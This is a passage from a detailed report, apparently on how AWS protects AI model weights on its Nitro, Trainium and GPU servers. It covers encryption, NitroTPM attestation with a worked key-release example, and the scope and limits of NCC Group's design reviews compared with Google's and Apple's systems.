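In the 2024 post, AWS says that all EFA communication is encrypted with no loss of performance. In its general data protection guide, AWS adds that Nitro hardware encrypts traffic between certain instance types with 256-bit keys, using a method that also detects tampering. This applies only if the instances are in the same region and in the same or directly connected private networks, and the traffic does not pass through a device such as a load balancer.

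The guide lists Trainium2, GB200 and the smaller Blackwell instances as supporting this encryption, but not Trainium3 or GB300. The list is probably out of date for GB300, because those servers use EFA too. AWS's Trainium3 page gives no details of network encryption.

This encryption protects traffic from someone tapping the cable but, as with storage, not from the Nitro hardware that does the encrypting.

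| Stage | Main protection from AWS staff | Encryption documented by AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Network and local disks | Encryption by Nitro hardware | Yes |
| Main memory | No staff access route | On some processors; no separate key for each instance |
| Main processor to accelerator | No staff access route | None |
| Accelerator memory | No staff access route | None |
| Trainium chip to Trainium chip | No staff access route | None |
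| NVIDIA GPU to NVIDIA GPU | No staff access route | A 2024 statement that GB200 supports it; no current confirmation |
| Server to server | Encryption by Nitro hardware | Yes, for listed instance types |

### The encrypted flow AWS planned

The 2024 post announced that AWS would extend its "end-to-end encrypted flow" from enclaves to accelerators, starting with Trainium2 and Blackwell. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* (2024) also reported this as a plan.

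The joint announcement with NVIDIA, from a month earlier, explains how the flow would work on GB200:

1. The customer encrypts its weights and training data with a key that it controls through KMS.
2. The customer starts an enclave alongside its GB200 instance.
3. KMS sends the key directly to the enclave. The April post adds that KMS would first check cryptographic evidence of which application is running.
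4. The enclave passes the key to the GB200 chip without exposing it to the customer's main virtual machine.

The chip could then presumably decrypt the weights itself, so the main virtual machine would handle only ciphertext. This would have differed from the usual Nitro design, in which the weights sit in plaintext in main memory before they reach the accelerator. It would also have protected the weights from the customer's own administrators, as the second principle requires.

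Amazon said in the announcement that NCC Group had independently verified Nitro's protection of code and data during processing. But NCC reviewed the design in 2023, before AWS offered GB200, so its review could not have covered this flow on the finished product. The announcement ends with a legal notice from NVIDIA that many of the products and features would be offered "on a when-and-if-available basis".

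### What has shipped

AWS has since released all four main platforms. Trainium2 came first, and GB200 servers followed on 9 July 2025, according to *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025). Trainium3 and GB300 became available that December. AWS announced GB300 in *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025).

| Platform | Nitro Enclaves | Encryption between servers | Encryption between chips | Planned encrypted flow |
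|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | Supported | Documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Trainium3 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| GB200 | Supported | Documented | Not documented as enabled | Not documented |
| GB300 | Not documented | Covered by AWS's general statement on EFA | Not documented as enabled | Not documented |

Even if a server supports enclaves, an enclave may not be able to use the server's accelerators. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* says that enclaves have no persistent storage or external networking, and it does not describe a way to connect one to an accelerator.

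AWS's launch post for the GB200 servers doesn't mention the encrypted flow to accelerators, though it has a section on security. That section repeats the promise that nobody at AWS can access customers' workloads, then describes the benefits of live updates. The GB300 notice covers only memory and computing power. Wilson's 2026 timeline of Nitro's security milestones doesn't include the flow either.

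According to AWS's specifications, the smaller Blackwell instance P6-B200 does not support Nitro Enclaves, so the flow could not work there as Amazon described it for GB200. AWS had said it planned to offer the flow on Blackwell GPU instances, without limiting it to GB200.

AWS did deliver part of the second principle by another method. *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*, a summary of a session at AWS's 2025 re:Invent conference, describes attesting ordinary virtual machines as a way to bring "enclave-like features" to GPU and accelerator instances. A customer that has shut out its own administrators in this way can set KMS to release the key for the weights only if the machine is running approved software. The virtual machine can then use its accelerators as usual.

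This is arguably more practical than the 2024 plan, because customers do not have to fit their software into an enclave. But it does not encrypt the weights as they move from main memory to the accelerator. It also depends on NitroTPM, a virtual security chip. AWS supports NitroTPM on the full-size Trainium2 instances and the Blackwell instances, but not on the smallest Trainium2 instance, the original Trainium instances or P4.

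AWS has probably not made its planned flow generally available, since it tends to advertise its security features and this one would have been a selling point. But AWS's documentation contains errors, so a feature missing from it may still exist. For example, the specifications list no accelerators for the Trainium2 instance used in UltraServers, although it has 16. AWS may also provide features privately to large customers such as Anthropic, which runs its models on hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips.

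This remains unclear with newer hardware. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS released servers with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips on 1 December 2026 and expects Trainium4 servers in the second half of 2027. In the quoted remarks, AWS chief executive Matt Garman credits Nitro with "enhanced security" but does not mention encryption between chips or an encrypted flow.

### Whether customers can turn on GPU-CC

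NVIDIA's GPU-CC mode could fill some of these gaps because it encrypts data travelling between a confidential VM and the GPU. Many of the GPUs AWS rents out support it, but the CPU must also support confidential VMs. NVIDIA requires AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX for the H100, and its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe the same kind of setup for the Blackwell B200.

AWS's specifications list AMD's SEV-SNP as unsupported on every accelerator instance and do not mention Intel's TDX. AWS's confidential computing page describes SEV-SNP but does not mention TDX or GPU-CC. GB200 servers cannot use SEV-SNP or TDX, because their Grace CPUs are Arm processors.

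Customers therefore almost certainly cannot turn on GPU-CC on AWS's H100 instances, and probably cannot on its other GPU instances, although AWS has not said so outright. This looks more like a choice by AWS, which already considers its customers protected from its staff, than a limitation of the servers' CPUs. AWS's main H100 servers use AMD CPUs from a generation that NVIDIA supports for GPU-CC, and its B200 servers use Intel CPUs from a generation that NVIDIA supports with the H100.

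Other large clouds have chosen differently. Su reports in *Now in General Availability* that Microsoft's Azure was the first cloud to offer confidential computing with H100 GPUs. Knowles (2025) reports in *Duality & Google Cloud launch confidential AI with GPU power* that Google Cloud offers it too.

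## Attestation: what a customer can check remotely

AWS customers probably cannot turn on GPU-CC, but they can get signed evidence of which software started on a GPU instance. Without such evidence, a remote customer has to take the operator's word for it. Asad and colleagues describe how someone could then alter the customer's code before loading it, run a different program that imitates the real one, or skip the promised encryption, all without the customer being able to tell.

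### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware loads a small boot program, which loads the operating system's kernel, which loads everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a platform configuration register (PCR), a small protected store. Software cannot write a value of its choice to these registers. It can only extend the existing value with a new measurement:

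`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the computer joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them. AWS uses SHA-384, which turns an input of any length into 384 bits.

Suppose a register starts at zero and the firmware runs program A and then program B. The register ends up holding H(H(0 || a) || b), where a and b are the hashes of the two programs. Changing either program or the order in which they run gives a different result. A's hash is already in the register by the time A runs, so to hide, a malicious A would have to find a further measurement that brings the register back to the expected value, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

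Measured boot lets any component run and leaves the judgement to whoever reads the registers afterwards. A separate feature, UEFI Secure Boot, halts the start-up if a component lacks a valid signature, as AWS's *Announcing the general availability of NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot* (2022) explains. With measured boot, the reader of the registers has to trust the first stage, because no earlier stage exists to measure it. On AWS, that stage is AWS's own firmware.

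### From enclaves to GPU instances

AWS first offered attestation with Nitro Enclaves, launched in October 2020 (AWS, 2020). When one of these isolated virtual machines starts, the hypervisor hashes the whole enclave image into a register and signs an attestation document containing the hash. Payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges use enclaves to protect keys and sign transactions.

AWS engineer Alex Graf confirmed in a 2025 conference talk that AWS enclaves cannot use accelerators. An enclave gets only processor cores, memory and a local channel to the instance it came from. Graf recommended that anyone who needs a GPU attest an ordinary instance instead. The blogger Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

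Ordinary instances gained the necessary registers in 2022 with NitroTPM, which follows the TPM 2.0 standard for security chips, according to AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances*. Customers could use NitroTPM for measured boot, but checking an instance remotely took several steps, and AWS's key management service, KMS, could not do the check for them.

AWS customers could already build an EC2 instance that shut out their own administrators, but they could not verify that a particular instance was configured this way. On 23 September 2025, AWS introduced EC2 instance attestation to make this possible, and says it covers "instances with AI chips and GPUs" (AWS, 2025). The feature combines a signed document like the enclave's, a way to build machine images with known hashes, and support in KMS.

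William Yap, the AWS product manager responsible, explained in the session *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing* why his team brought the enclave's attestation to instances. Customers with AI workloads wanted accelerators, storage and fast networking, and an enclave with all of those would have looked much like an instance. A company serving a large model could not have used enclaves, because the model's weights have to reach an accelerator.

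AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists hardware including full-size Trainium2, the smaller Blackwell instances, the H100 family and Inferentia. It does not name Trainium3, the GB200 and GB300 servers, or the new Rubin servers, which Haranas identifies as the P7 series. The list may not yet cover the newest products, but a customer planning to use the largest machines should check that they support NitroTPM before relying on attestation.

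### Releasing a model's key to a GPU instance

In the same talk, Graf's colleague Sudhir demonstrated how a model owner could let another company run its model without letting it copy the weights. The other company might be a hospital that wants to keep its prompts in its own AWS account. The steps below follow that demonstration, with details from AWS's guides.

1. The model owner builds a machine image with an open-source tool called KIWI NG. The recipe leaves out every program that would let someone log in, including SSH, and makes the main file system read-only.
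2. A Linux feature called dm-verity computes a hash that covers every block of the file system. The build tool puts this hash in the kernel's command line, a string of settings that the kernel reads when it starts. It then packs the kernel, its early start-up files and the command line into one boot file.
3. Another tool calculates the values that an instance started from this image should have in its registers. The owner records them.
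4. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a master key held in KMS, and uploads both encrypted files. Sudhir used Mistral 7B, a small open model of about 4 gigabytes.
5. The owner adds a condition to the master key's policy. KMS may decrypt the data key only if the request comes with an attestation document whose register values match the recorded ones.
6. The hospital launches a G5 instance, which has an NVIDIA A10G GPU, from the owner's image. AWS's firmware hashes the boot file into PCR4 and then runs it.
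7. The instance creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests an attestation document that includes the public key. The Nitro hypervisor signs the document.
8. The instance sends the document and the encrypted data key to KMS. KMS checks the signature and compares the registers with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the instance's public key, and sends it back.
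9. The instance recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads them into a model server that uses the GPU.

The hospital's administrators can send prompts to the model but cannot log in to the machine that holds it. Someone who copies the attestation document gains nothing by sending it to KMS again, because only the original instance has the private key needed to read the reply. A customer that runs its own checking service can instead send the instance a random number to include in the document, which proves the document is new.

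The table lists the registers that matter in this example. The first four rows follow AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, and Sudhir added the last.

| Register | What it records | How the parties can use it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 and PCR1 | AWS's early boot code and its data | Not useful, because AWS keeps the values constant |
| PCR4 | The boot file | The owner requires an exact match |
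| PCR7 | The Secure Boot policy | The owner can accept any image signed with its certificate |
| PCR12 | Extra settings passed to the boot file | The owner requires zeros, meaning no extra settings |
| PCR15 | In the demonstration, a hash of the weights | The hospital can check that it is talking to the right model |

### Changing one byte

Suppose someone at the hospital changes one byte of a configuration file to re-enable logins, then rebuilds the image. The block containing that byte has a new hash, so dm-verity's overall hash changes too. That hash is part of the command line, which is part of the boot file, so PCR4 also changes. The instance starts normally, but KMS finds no match and denies the request, so the hospital cannot decrypt the weights.

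The attacker might instead edit the disk and leave the boot file alone. PCR4 would then match, but the altered block would not match the hash in the kernel's command line, so reading the block would fail.

For a time, an attacker could get around both checks. OSV's *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (December 2025), a medium-severity security advisory, concerns AWS's tool for calculating the expected values. If Secure Boot is off, the boot file accepts extra command-line settings. An administrator of the account running the instance could use them to switch off the file-system check without changing PCR4. The extra settings do change PCR12, but the tool's early version gave owners no expected value for that register. Version 1.1.0 adds it, according to Mondoo's *GHSA xrv8 2pf5 f3q7*.

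The measurements worked as designed, but some policies checked too few of them. Graf had told his audience that PCR4 alone accounted for everything in the image, though Sudhir recommended also checking PCR7 and PCR12. The sample policy in AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* checks only PCR4, so an owner who copied it and left Secure Boot off would have this weakness.

Exact matching is also inconvenient, since every software update changes PCR4 and requires a new policy. An owner can avoid this by signing its images and checking PCR7 instead, which stays the same as long as the certificate does. But old images with known flaws also pass until the owner issues a new certificate.

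An owner can also undermine the scheme by not writing a key policy. KMS then creates a default policy that gives the owner's account full use of the key, including decryption without attestation. This would let the owner's own administrators bypass the check, though it would not help the hospital. AWS recommends removing that general permission to decrypt.

Finally, the registers record how the instance started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that software changes made after launch affect the measurements only if they survive a restart. If the hospital took control of the model server by sending a request that exploited a bug, the instance could still produce a document with the expected PCR4. The owner therefore has to worry about flaws in the approved software as well as about unapproved software.

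### What AWS's signature establishes

Graf argued that an attestation document proves both that the instance is running the exact image its owner built and that it is running on the Nitro System, where AWS's operators have no access. The first claim is sound if AWS's system reports the registers accurately and the owner checks the right ones. The second relies on much more than the document, because a valid signature shows only that someone used AWS's attestation key. The evidence that the machines with access to that key shut out AWS's staff is AWS's account of its own design.

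AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* places the root of trust "within the AWS Nitro system", and AWS also runs the certificate authority that certifies the signing keys. Trail of Bits, a security firm that has studied the attack surface of enclaves, tells developers in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* that the hypervisor is trusted and "we must assume it behaves correctly and not maliciously". The same assumption applies to instance attestation, because the hypervisor signs those documents too.

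A malicious hypervisor could start an altered image and sign a document reporting the PCR4 of the approved one. KMS would then release the data key to the altered image. The hypervisor could also steal the weights without reporting any false measurements, by starting the approved image, waiting for the instance to decrypt the weights, and reading them from memory. The model owner couldn't detect this theft by checking the attestation document, because everything in it would be correct.

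The document does not identify the hypervisor's version either, because none of the registers that AWS lists contains a measurement of the hypervisor or the Nitro Cards' firmware. Even the early boot code that AWS supplies inside the instance has constant values in PCR0 and PCR1, which AWS says allows it to update that code safely. This keeps customers' key policies working when AWS fixes a bug, but it also means that AWS could replace the hypervisor under a running instance without changing any measurement the customer can see.

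On AMD's SEV-SNP, by contrast, the key that signs a confidential VM's attestation report is rooted in AMD's chip, so the hypervisor's owner cannot simply sign a false one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which concerns attestation of confidential VMs, assumes that the cloud provider has not tampered with the physical hardware but treats all of the provider's software as potentially hostile. NitroTPM's attestation documents are no use under that assumption because the provider's software signs them.

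In the example, AWS also checks the evidence, because it runs KMS. A customer can replace KMS with its own key service and verify documents against AWS's published root certificate. This keeps the master key away from AWS and lets the customer set stricter rules, but it does not reduce the customer's reliance on the hypervisor, because the data key still ends up in the memory of an AWS server. AWS also tells customers who do this to turn off certificate revocation checks, so if a signing key leaked, their verifiers would keep accepting documents signed with it until its certificate expired.

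Attestation is still useful against weaker adversaries. It gives strong evidence that the customer's own administrators have not tampered with the software, because they control neither the hypervisor nor the signing key. It could also expose a rogue AWS employee who swapped the customer's disk image but could not alter the hypervisor, because PCR4 would no longer match. It adds almost no assurance against AWS as a company beyond the promise customers already had.

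### Whether the document covers the accelerator

AWS describes no register for accelerator firmware, though its statement that attestation covers instances with GPUs is easy to read as meaning that AWS measures the GPU. Yap gave a similar impression when he said that NitroTPM measures "everything about that EC2 instance" and that the accelerator is within the instance's protected boundary.

The registers that come closest to covering accelerator firmware are PCR2 and PCR3, which AWS describes as recording "extended or pluggable" code and data. On an ordinary PC, PCR2 covers start-up code from plug-in cards, so a GPU's start-up code could in principle be recorded there. AWS does not say whether it is, and recommends neither register for validating an image. The attestation document therefore almost certainly does not include a measurement of the firmware running on the accelerator, though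 AWS has not confirmed this.

The measurement covers the accelerator's driver, because the driver is part of the machine image. If the driver loads firmware onto the chip from a file in the image, PCR4 covers that file too. The measurement doesn't cover firmware already stored on the accelerator or its circuit board. Someone able to replace that firmware could perhaps copy weights out of the accelerator's memory while the instance kept producing valid attestation documents.

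The model owner could try to fill the gap with a spare register, as Sudhir did with the hash of the weights. Software in the image could request the GPU's firmware version and record the reply in PCR15. But altered firmware could report the expected version. A more reliable reply would need a signature from a key built into the chip, which NVIDIA provides through a certificate chain for its GPUs.

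The document also has no field for memory encryption, so a customer cannot use it to distinguish the G5 server in the demonstration, whose main memory has no documented encryption, from a better-protected machine.

### Who can interpret a hash

The PCR4 value is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters. The model owner knows what it stands for, having built the image, but the hospital does not. If the owner tells the hospital which value to expect, a match shows that the instance is running the image the owner intended. It doesn't show what that image does with the hospital's prompts, which it might be copying to the owner.

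To rule this out, the hospital, or an auditor it trusts, would need to obtain and read the source code and build recipe, build the image itself, and get exactly the same hash. Software builds often include the build time or pick up newer versions of some component, and a single different byte changes the hash. Sudhir showed a second version of his image made with Nix, a build system designed to give identical results each time. A post on the NixOS forum, *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS*, quotes a description of the resulting images as "bit-by-bit reproducible". Some services also list every approved version in a public log, so outsiders can see when the software changes.

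Graf said that designers of these systems typically assume the code is public and only the data is private. But a model owner may not want to publish its serving software, which can be valuable in itself. Graf suggested treating secret code like data, so that the image contains only a small public program that obtains the key and decrypts the rest. This protects the owner's secrets from the hospital, but PCR4 no longer covers the code that handles the hospital's prompts.

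The hypervisor would pose the same problem. If AWS began to include a hash of it in attestation documents, customers could notice when it changed, but without the source code or a trusted auditor's report, they would not know whether AWS had fixed a bug or added a back door.

### Dependence on digital signatures

Even with an honest operator, attestation works only if nobody else can produce the operator's signature. AWS signs its documents with a 384-bit elliptic-curve algorithm. Anyone able to derive a private signing key from its public key could sign a document containing any measurements. With such a document, the hospital in the example could request the data key from an ordinary computer and obtain the weights. On other platforms, researchers have forged attestations by extracting keys from the hardware, without breaking the mathematics.

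The example also uses the RSA algorithm to protect the data key on its way back from KMS. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) states that the instance's public key must be RSA, but Trail of Bits advises enclave developers to avoid RSA for this purpose if they can.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that the companies' unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithm, so it does not show whether AWS's signatures are affected. The companies said that the newer American post-quantum standards were unaffected, but those standards do not include RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

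If AWS had to change its signature algorithm, getting customers to update might be harder than updating its own servers. Every customer that checks attestation documents with its own software relies on a stored copy of the root certificate, which has a lifetime of 30 years. Each would have to install a new root certificate and change its software to accept the new signatures.

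## Independent design reviews: interviews and documents

Even with attestation, AWS's customers rely on a hypervisor and firmware that they cannot inspect. An outside firm can inspect some of this for them if the cloud operator gives it access. AWS has published one such assessment of Nitro, a design review it commissioned from the British firm NCC Group. NCC judged whether the system would meet AWS's claims if AWS had built it as described.

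### The seven claims

AWS engaged NCC in the last quarter of 2022, and NCC did the review in the first quarter of 2023. Redford (2023) announced the result in *Public Report* on NCC's website on 3 May. AWS supplied seven claims about its production servers, and Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all of them. But each claim also depends on parts of the built server that they did not inspect.

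| AWS's claim | Why the reviewers accepted it | What must also be true of the built server |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot log in to the server | The design has no shell, no way to enable one and no exceptions | The hypervisor and card software contain no hidden login |
| No administrative API can access customer content on the server | No command reads content, moves it somewhere readable or weakens its protection | The code behind each command does only what AWS describes |
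| Staff cannot access content in instance storage or on encrypted EBS disks | The stored data is encrypted, and no command opens it | The Nitro Cards encrypt correctly and keep their keys private |
| Staff cannot access encrypted data crossing the network | The algorithms are suitable, and staff cannot get the keys or turn encryption off | The same |
| Using the administrative API always requires authentication and authorization | Each request needs a short-lived token limited to certain resources | The token service and the server check requests correctly |
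| AWS always logs use of the administrative API | The system records every attempt, including failures | No command skips the log |
| Servers run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and staff cannot install code directly | The server starts securely, and the development process gives nobody an opening to add unauthorised functions | The boot code, signing service and deployment service work as AWS describes |

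"Instance storage" in the third claim means the drives inside the server, not its main memory. The claim also leaves out unencrypted EBS disks, which customers can still choose.

### How the reviewers worked

Redford and Kuan got most of their information from interviews and AWS's design documents. They spoke to several Distinguished Engineers who work on Nitro, including the lead developer, about the system's origins, goals and limits. AWS also showed them material by screen sharing.

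The reviewers read five internal documents on an AWS system and made no copies. The most useful was probably a detailed account of the controls against staff access. It covered the trusted computing base, the functions of the administrative API and AWS's threat models. The others were an early design document, a description of how EC2's internal components establish trust in one another, a specification of the token for administrative requests, and an account of the pipeline that distributes Nitro software.

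AWS had blacked out parts of the pipeline document, and the reviewers do not say which parts. The missing passages could matter because the seventh claim depends on that pipeline, though AWS may only have removed details of unrelated systems.

The reviewers considered the system from the positions of an administrator, a Nitro developer and other employees, including those who assign tasks and permissions to staff. They also looked for ways into a server other than the administrative API and found none. According to their report, administrators can reach the servers only through this API, and no other staff can use it.

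Their reasoning is partly about incentives. They write that AWS staff have no reason to hold the access to customer data that administrators often have to a company's own systems, and that such access would run against AWS's business goals. In assessing the seventh claim, they also argue that everyone with authority over the software has reason to keep unauthorised functions out. This is probably true of nearly all AWS engineers, but it is weak evidence about an engineer whom a rival has bribed or a company under a court order, and a customer with valuable weights has to consider both.

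### What the reviewers left out

Redford and Kuan did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, or the cards' firmware and software. They also excluded EC2's wider control services and the physical security of the data centres.

These exclusions cover most of the components that handle customer data. A flaw in the hypervisor or the cards could expose a customer's weights even if every administrative command worked as designed.

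Because the review excluded the control services, it also doesn't show how KMS confirms that it is encrypting a disk's key for the right server. The internal document on trust between EC2 components may well cover this, but the reviewers published no details from it.

NCC's reviewers did not examine any component's code in detail or do any hands-on testing. Their judgment that the monitoring of administrative commands is effective relies on internal red-team exercises, in which people act as attackers. They write that NCC cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them, or for whether the built system matches the design.

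The review also covers the system only as it was in early 2023. It gives no assurance about later changes, such as AWS's addition of instance attestation and the Isolation Engine.

### Memory and accelerators

None of the seven claims mentions main memory. The second comes closest, because "customer content on the underlying host" would naturally include whatever is in the server's memory. If that claim is true, no administrative command can copy a model's weights out of memory, but the claim doesn't rule out a modified hypervisor reading them.

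None of the claims mentions an accelerator either. The ban on logging in should apply to GPU servers as much as to other Nitro servers. Redford and Kuan do not say whether "host" includes the accelerator. If it does, no administrative command can fetch data from the accelerator. They also do not discuss the accelerator's firmware, its link to the main processor or the links between accelerators.

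An AI company can therefore take the review as support for AWS's statement that it designed no command for reading customers' data from a server. The review adds very little about what protects weights after they reach an accelerator.

### How AWS describes the result

Liguori wrote on AWS's blog that NCC had "affirmed our claims", and quoted the reviewers as finding no gaps that would compromise "[AWS] security claims". Another AWS announcement, in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, quotes the same sentence with "these security claims". The word "these" limits the finding to the claims under review, and Liguori's replacement removes that limit. However, he lists the seven claims immediately afterwards, so readers can see what NCC assessed.

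Later in the post, though, Liguori adds that no system or person can "read the memory of EC2 instances". That statement was not one of the seven claims AWS put to NCC, but a quick reader could easily assume it was.

AWS's later summaries of NCC's review are less precise. In its April 2024 post on generative AI, AWS extended its promise about staff access to Trainium, Inferentia and GPUs, and shortly afterwards wrote that NCC had "validated" Nitro's design. Rama (2024) repeated the point about NCC in AWSInsider's report on AWS's plans to encrypt data on its way to accelerators. AWS's sentence is defensible on its own, because NCC did review the design, but its position soon after the promise about accelerators suggests that NCC had reviewed them too.

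Wilson went further at the Confidential Compute Summit on 24 June 2026, where one of his slides described the review as having "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". NCC found only that the Nitro design, as AWS described it in early 2023, was sufficient to support seven claims about staff access and the administrative API. Wilson's other slides included claims about instance memory and AI accelerators that were not among those seven.

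### What a design review can find

A design review can find design flaws that would make a system's claims false even if every line of code were correct. For example, the first claim would have been false if AWS had kept an emergency login for serious faults. Someone testing a single server might miss that login, especially if it worked only during an emergency, but a reviewer reading the design documents would probably notice it.

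Testing also cannot easily show that something is absent, such as a way for staff to get into a server. Testers who try a hundred ways in and fail have learned little about the ways they didn't try. To conclude that staff have no way in, a reviewer has to know every route into the server. The design is the natural place to look for these routes, but a list drawn from it is only as complete as the documents and the engineers' memories.

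Interviews make deception harder. Redford and Kuan could ask several engineers follow-up questions and compare their answers with internal documents, including one from early in Nitro's development. AWS would have needed to keep a false story consistent across all of these, which is unlikely. These checks are less likely to catch an honest mistake, because the engineers' answers and the documents might contain the same error about what the code does.

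The review is therefore good evidence that AWS meant to run Nitro without staff access and had a coherent plan for doing so. It does not show that the hypervisor is free of exploitable bugs or that production servers match the plan, and it is no evidence that AWS as a company would be unable to change the software.

### The review of Amazon EKS

AWS hired NCC again in 2025 to review Amazon EKS, a service that runs Kubernetes for customers. Kubernetes is software that manages programs across many servers. AWS operates the servers that control each Kubernetes system, and customers can see little of what happens on them.

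Natesan and Leadbeater (2025), in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, marked all eight of AWS's claims "Confirmed" after a six-week review. Like the Nitro reviewers, they relied on interviews, screen sharing and internal documents that stayed on an AWS system. AWS also gave them some evidence about its working practices, for example that staff have access only while on call. AWS's claim that staff have no technical means to "read, copy, extract, modify, or otherwise access" customer content on the control servers was more direct than anything in the Nitro review.

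AWS also claims that the internal commands its staff use on the control servers cannot reach content on the servers that run the customer's programs. Natesan and Leadbeater accept this because staff can run only commands on an approved list, with approved arguments. But the list and the code that enforces it were outside the scope of their review, so they had no way of knowing whether an approved command could copy a customer's file, which would make the claim false.

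They also did not examine automated accounts with access to EKS, or who holds their credentials. An employee who obtained those credentials might have a route that the review did not cover.

The reviewers rely on Nitro to keep data in the control servers' memory private. AWS confirms in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* that all of these servers run on Nitro. NCC left the Nitro hypervisor out of its 2023 review, so neither report gives customers an outside assessment of the layer that protects this memory.

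### Google's Private AI Compute

Google let the same firm examine its Private AI Compute system in much more depth. The system handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Each request passes through servers running in trusted execution environments and then reaches Google's own accelerators, called TPUs.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review programme in which ten consultants spent 100 person-days: 21 on the architecture, 64 on detailed reviews of selected parts and 15 on the public summary. The architecture phase explicitly covered the TPU platform, but the programme excluded the platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP.

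In the detailed phase, the consultants read source code. One function checks that an encrypted connection is tied to the machine that produced an attestation. It runs this check once for each successful attestation result, so if there are none, it checks nothing and reports success. The consultants called the function "a bit fragile" and suggested that Google make it report failure in that case, although this should not arise in normal use. A reviewer with only a description of the design would almost certainly have missed the problem.

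The reviewers also asked what happens to private data when a program crashes. Google had disabled core dumps, the files that record a program's memory when it fails. Google deliberately crashed three programs over a shared screen, and no dump appeared. But developers could still read the programs' error output, which would expose any private data that a program had written there. Google replied that it strips such data automatically.

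The consultants made eleven findings, of which three were medium risk, four were low risk and four were informational. One medium-risk finding was that someone inside Google might be able to link a request to a user by comparing when the user's phone first made contact and when the request arrived. Where Anderson and colleagues give a finding's origin, it is the detailed phase rather than the architecture phase. Some of these findings, including the timing attack, are weaknesses in the design, so a design review with a broad enough scope could have caught them.

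| | Nitro, 2023 | Amazon EKS, 2025 | Private AI Compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Several months, including planning | Six weeks, including planning | 100 person-days |
| Material | Interviews, documents, screen sharing | The same, plus some evidence of working practices | Documents, interviews, screen sharing, source code and configuration files |
| Hands-on testing | None | None | Very little; NCC recommended more |
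| Accelerators | Not named | Not named | TPU platform, at the level of architecture |
| Result | Design supports all seven claims | Design supports all eight claims | Eleven findings |

Anderson and colleagues also discuss what the operator could do as a company, which neither AWS review covers. They consider Google's protection against malicious insiders strong, but conclude that Google could still expose users' data if it decided to "as a whole organization". An accelerator has to process plaintext, so whoever designs the chip can build in a hidden way to extract it. In theory, homomorphic encryption or splitting each computation among independent companies could remove that power. But both techniques can handle only simple tasks so far, and AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation.

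Google could copy user data without altering a chip because, as the consultants describe, the central system that authorises its servers could approve a modified server that sends the data elsewhere. AWS could do something comparable through its signing system, and Amazon designs Trainium just as Google designs the TPU, so the same conclusion applies to AWS.

### Letting strangers check

Google publishes cryptographic hashes of the programs that its Private AI Compute servers run, but Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and the people it admits to its internal systems could verify anything. Google calls the outside review "a foundational step" and promises more independent verification over time. It plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence that phones and servers exchange.

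eWeek's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* likens Google's system to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which does a similar job for Apple devices. Apple allows more outside inspection because it publishes both the software images that its servers run and a log of them. Researchers can analyze the software without waiting for Apple to choose them as auditors.

The log also makes it harder for Apple to direct one person's requests to a modified server. Apple designed its devices to send requests only to servers whose attested software appears in the log, so any modified software would have to appear there too, where researchers could find it.

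This doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a flaw, since compiled software is slow and difficult to read. It also doesn't cover hidden functions in the chips, which Apple designs itself. By Anderson and colleagues' reasoning, Apple therefore keeps the same ultimate power over user data as Google.

AWS's documents don't describe a public log or public images of the Nitro hypervisor or the cards' firmware. With such images, researchers could begin to check whether the hypervisor matches the design that NCC accepted. Apple has accepted the risk that attackers would study such images too, though AWS might object to it.

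### Who pays and who sets the questions

AWS paid for both of its reviews, and Google paid for its own. A security firm may lose future work if it embarrasses a client, and both companies have hired NCC more than once. But a firm also has to protect its reputation, because customers will have little trust in its approval if they think anyone can buy it.

Payment does not seem to determine the result of a review, since Google paid for a report with eleven findings and NCC published it. A closer inspection can also find no problems. Gazdag (2022), in *Public Report*, found no vulnerabilities in Confidential Space, Google's service for running attested software, in a review for which NCC received source code. NCC reviewed the service again in 2025 and, according to NCC Group's *Public Report*, mainly tested it while it was running in a production environment. NCC evidently does hands-on testing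 when a client's brief includes it, so the AWS reviews lacked testing because of their scope rather than the firm's abilities.

The choice of questions probably affects a review's conclusions more than the payment does. AWS wrote the seven Nitro claims, which all concern its staff, its administrative commands or the process for installing software. NCC could assess every claim honestly without considering whether AWS itself might decide to read a customer's weights. The consultants on Google's review treated the provider as a possible attacker and reached a less flattering conclusion, although Google's system may be no weaker than AWS's.

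A client can also commission several reviews and publish only the favourable ones. There is no evidence that AWS did this, but Redford and Kuan mention other, unnamed projects that dealt with physical attacks. A favourable report would be stronger evidence if AWS had committed in advance to publishing whatever NCC found.

### Newer assessments

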